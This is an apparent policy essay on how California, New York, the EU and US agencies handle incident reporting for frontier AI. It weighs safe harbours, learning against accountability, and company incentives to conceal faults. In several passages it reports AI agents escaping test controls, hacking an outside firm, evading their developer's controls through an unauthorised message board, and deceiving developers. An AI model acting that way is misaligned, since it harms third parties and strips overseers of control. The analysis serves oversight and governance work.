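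The scope of the bar also matters, because a bar that covers everything found by following up the report can amount to immunity. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress in 1987 on the condition that prosecutors could not use his testimony against him. A jury later convicted him, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because his televised testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial, and prosecutors dropped the case.

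Congress gave narrower protection in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The law requires companies to report attacks, and it keeps the reports and any drafts written only to prepare them out of court. It doesn't protect other documents, so a company can't hide its server logs by attaching them to a report. Hospitals have tested a similar limit, and in 2016 the US health department warned them that they couldn't avoid other legal duties by putting required records into a protected safety-reporting system.

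A legislature can also protect an engineer who files a safety report without protecting her employer. It could forbid prosecutors and managers from using the report against her while letting a victim use it against the company. That would remove her fear of punishment, but the company would still have a reason to discourage her from reporting.

### The rules for AI companies in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and they can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The US technical standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued voluntary guidance on 16 October.

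| Rule | What companies report | Deadline | Confidentiality | Investigation | Duty to fix the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Loss of control, or unauthorised access to a model's weights, that kills or injures someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Exempt from public-records requests | No independent investigation required | Only what the company's own safety framework promises |
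| RAISE Act | Safety incidents; the 2025 bill included some that had not yet caused harm | 72 hours | Goes to a state office instead of being published | No independent investigation required | None specific to incidents |
| EU AI Act and code | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act, 2 to 15 days under the code | Officials must protect confidential information and trade secrets | The company analyses the cause; no independent investigation required | The report covers possible remedies, and the European Commission can demand some |
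| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Control incidents and near misses, all voluntarily | None of its own | No rule on legal privilege | The company preserves evidence and reconstructs events; outside audit advisable | Check that stronger controls work before restarting, also voluntary |

*California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum penalty for a large AI developer that fails to report at $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and victims can't sue over a breach of the reporting duty.

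New York's reporting threshold may be lower than California's. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* quotes the 2025 New York bill, which covered certain incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that had not yet led to harm. Legislators later amended the act, drawing on California's law, so the final threshold may be closer to California's.

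The American guidance has the widest definitions. Federal agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. In a "control incident", an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on a task or the operator's ability to oversee it. In a "control near-miss", this doesn't happen, but there is a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk that it will. Hoefer notes that an event can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. It doesn't count if an attacker induced the agent's actions, for example by planting instructions on a web page.

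The guidance also gives the most detail about repairs. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should rebuild the environment from verified software, test that monitoring and shutdown work, and replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. Managers should then record what risk remains and why they accept it. Replaying the incident is an outcome measure, and few of the companies discussed earlier used one, but the guidance does not compel companies to do it.

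Lawyers expect courts to use these practices as a standard of reasonable care, which would give companies a reason to follow them. But the same article advises companies to have a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate, because the guidance doesn't address legal privilege. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that this arrangement kept useful findings from engineers after data breaches. A voluntary standard could therefore lead some companies to improve their test computers and others to move investigations to their legal departments.

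### The open connection under each rule

If the invented company's engineer finds the open connection before any model has used it, the company has no incident to report under SB 53. A large developer must send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months, and it might mention the weakness there. New York's 2025 wording could have covered the connection if the company had been testing a model capable of very destructive attacks. The open connection isn't a serious incident in Europe, but it is probably a near miss under the American guidance, because developers should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their set-up.

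Suppose a model goes through the connection and copies a small firm's customer records. California still wouldn't require a report unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Under the EU code, the company would have five days to report the breach if it was serious. Under the American guidance, this would be a control incident if the company had told the model to attack only fictional targets. The company should then notify the firm, but the firm couldn't use the guidance to demand an explanation.

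*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive at a security company, makes a broader version of this complaint. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, yet NIST's guidance is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents. He reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of the Medicare breach. His company sells security products to potential victims, but the complaint is fair. The guidance does include notifying affected parties, but developers can ignore that part, like the rest of it.

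Federal law does not fill the gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists two 2024 bills that would have created or explored voluntary reporting through NIST. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and any bill still pending in December 2026 will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials. NIST plans further guidance on AI misuse and malfunctions and on sharing incident information, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. None of these measures creates a general duty to report.

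### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

State officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

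Nobody died or was injured in the attack, which rules out the categories for loss of control and stolen weights. The damage was also far below the act's threshold for a catastrophe. California State Assembly staff noted in a committee analysis that amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Lawmakers therefore chose to leave out many close calls. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

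It is less clear whether the category for deception applied. Mission Local describes the act as covering incidents outside an evaluation, but this category excludes deception only in tests designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, so the exclusion may not have applied. An official could have argued that the agents evaded OpenAI's controls through their unauthorised message board, but would also have had to show that the agents used deception and that it demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

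OpenAI notified the European authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. But European rules did not require an independent investigation, or require OpenAI to routinely share the lessons with other developers.

Falling below the threshold did not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's law against unfair business practices. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, adds that the state wants civil penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI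 operates. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major developer had found.

A company that wanted to avoid a lawsuit like this one would have reasons both to say less and to say more. It might conclude that admitting an incident leads to court. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and Bonta's allegations concern inadequate safeguards and misleading public statements as well as the attack. He also complains that OpenAI failed to give detailed information about dozens of other incidents.

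California may soon lower the reporting threshold. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes an amendment suggested by OpenAI, which would require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face attack well, but it might not cover an open connection that no model had used.

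Governor Newsom's experts published their recommendations on 18 November. They want companies to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They also suggest that state officials, rather than the companies, could assign auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a state hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Newsom wants the legislature to act within 30 days of his late-November request, before he leaves office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

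### Learning and accountability need different systems

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides, and identified seven choices that designers of reporting systems have to make. They found that few systems aim at both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite choices. The table sets out the seven choices for the open connection.

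| Dimension | Main options | A system for learning | A system for accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning, accountability | Find the cause and warn others | Establish who is responsible |
| Who reports, and to whom | Staff, companies, users, victims, governments | Engineers report to a body that can't punish them | Companies and victims report to a regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety | Any type that may break a legal duty |
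| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | All four | Mainly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Confidential, so that analysts can ask questions | Open to the regulator |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Share the cause with other developers | Audit the company or penalise it |

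Wei and Heim use "hazard" for a dangerous condition inside a system, "situation" for a hazard exposed to the outside world, and "near miss" for an event that could have caused harm. By these definitions, an open connection that no model has used may not be a near miss. A law that covered only near misses could therefore exclude such problems when they are easiest to fix.

Their solution is to run separate systems for separate goals. A regulator could require companies to report serious incidents while an independent body collected confidential reports from engineers. It is hard to decide what the two may tell each other. Engineers will stop trusting the independent body if it passes on everything, but if it passes on nothing, the regulator may not hear about a danger that could soon kill someone. NASA's system deals with this by sending reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with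 the names attached.

Several reporting systems also catch incidents that a single system would miss. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator's systems receive reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. For AI, those with useful information include owners of systems that a model has entered and firms that supply test environments. If only developers could file reports, the moderator of the German wiki would have had nowhere to send one.

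### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara, argues that the public learned of the 2026 incidents mainly from companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends seven changes:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
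3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent's actions to their source.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they make the changes, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

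The first two recommendations would have brought the Hugging Face attack within California's law, and could have covered the open connection if "near miss" included dangerous conditions. Better tracing would have helped the wiki's moderator find out whose agents were filling the site with posts. Only the last recommendation directly requires a company to change anything, and the company could still comply by adding a checklist unless the regulator asked for a design change.

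Compulsory reporting of near misses could also produce a lot of paperwork. The security executive in TechRadar counts more than 80 incidents at the four developers, including some they had not disclosed. If near misses were 10 to 300 times as common, as the National Patient Safety Foundation estimates for health care, there would be 800 to 24,000. The ratio for AI may be quite different, but a small state office couldn't properly investigate even 800. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, lists sorting incident reports by importance among the early decisions California has to make. One option is to require a one-page notice for most near misses and a full investigation for the few that reveal a new kind of failure.

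Investigators can also assign responsibility for repairs before anyone settles who should pay. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) divide responsibility for preventing further incidents among developers, test partners, platforms and others, and keep this separate from blame and legal liability. For the open connection, the test team might have to change the server, and the firm that supplied it might have to turn forwarding off by default. Both could start that week, even if the dispute over compensation lasted years.

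### Do safe harbours reward companies that repair nothing?

Proposals for safe harbours differ in what they would protect. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from a policy institute, would protect companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". Read narrowly, this covers only liability for sending a report. Read broadly, it might also limit what victims could recover for the harm the report describes. The proposal also suggests that companies pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. This would reward continued reporting, but it would reward repairs only if "good faith" included making them.

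When State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025, it was a stronger kind of safe harbour that would have given developers with an approved certificate a defence against some lawsuits over injury and damage. Newsom signed the act in September 2026. His announcement, reprinted in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), describes a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and mentions no liability protection. The defence may still be in the final act, since an announcement can leave out an important clause. If it is, a certificate could reduce a victim's compensation even if the developer made no new design change.

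The US Environmental Protection Agency has long offered a safe harbour to companies that correct their own violations. Under its audit policy, a company can avoid most of a penalty if it finds a violation itself, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious actual harm. The agency can still collect what the company saved by breaking the rule, so that companies don't profit from delaying compliance.

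Jodi Short and Michael Toffel reported in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under this policy after recent inspections or other enforcement. This is evidence against the simple claim that the threat of punishment makes companies hide violations. A company that expects an inspector to find a problem has a reason to report it first if reporting reduces the penalty.

A hypothetical calculation shows how the two threats interact. Suppose a new rule fines a company $2 million if any of its test computers has an outside connection. Redesigning the isolation costs $0.8 million, and a regulator has a 20% chance of finding the connection if the company doesn't report it. The calculation excludes lawsuits because most victims of this company couldn't successfully sue.

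| Expected cost to the company ($ million) | Say nothing, leave it open | Report it, leave it open | Report it and redesign | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine in every case | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | Say nothing |
| No fine after any report | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | Report without repairing |
| No fine after a report and a verified repair | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 | Say nothing |
| The same, with a $5 million fine for concealment | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | Report and redesign |

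The first two rows each support one side of the argument, because a fine that a company can't reduce by reporting encourages silence, and a safe harbour for any report lets the company leave the connection open. In the third row, a safe harbour that requires a repair still fails because the expected cost of silence is half the cost of redesigning. The regulator needs either a heavier penalty for concealment or more than a 40% chance of finding the connection. At a 20% chance of detection, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would add only $0.2 million to the expected cost of silence.

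The company could also repair the connection without reporting the fault. If it could delete the logs that showed the fault, the repair would cost the same $0.8 million as reporting and redesigning, and other developers would learn nothing. GovAI's proposal to specify what data companies must keep would make an unreported repair riskier.

There is stronger evidence that fear discourages reporting among pilots and air traffic controllers than among companies. An employee may lose her career over one mistake, whereas a large company can weigh a fine against the cost of a repair. This supports giving engineers broad protection and their employers a much narrower safe harbour, which waives the fine but still lets victims claim compensation. The company should have to prove the repair worked before the fine is waived.
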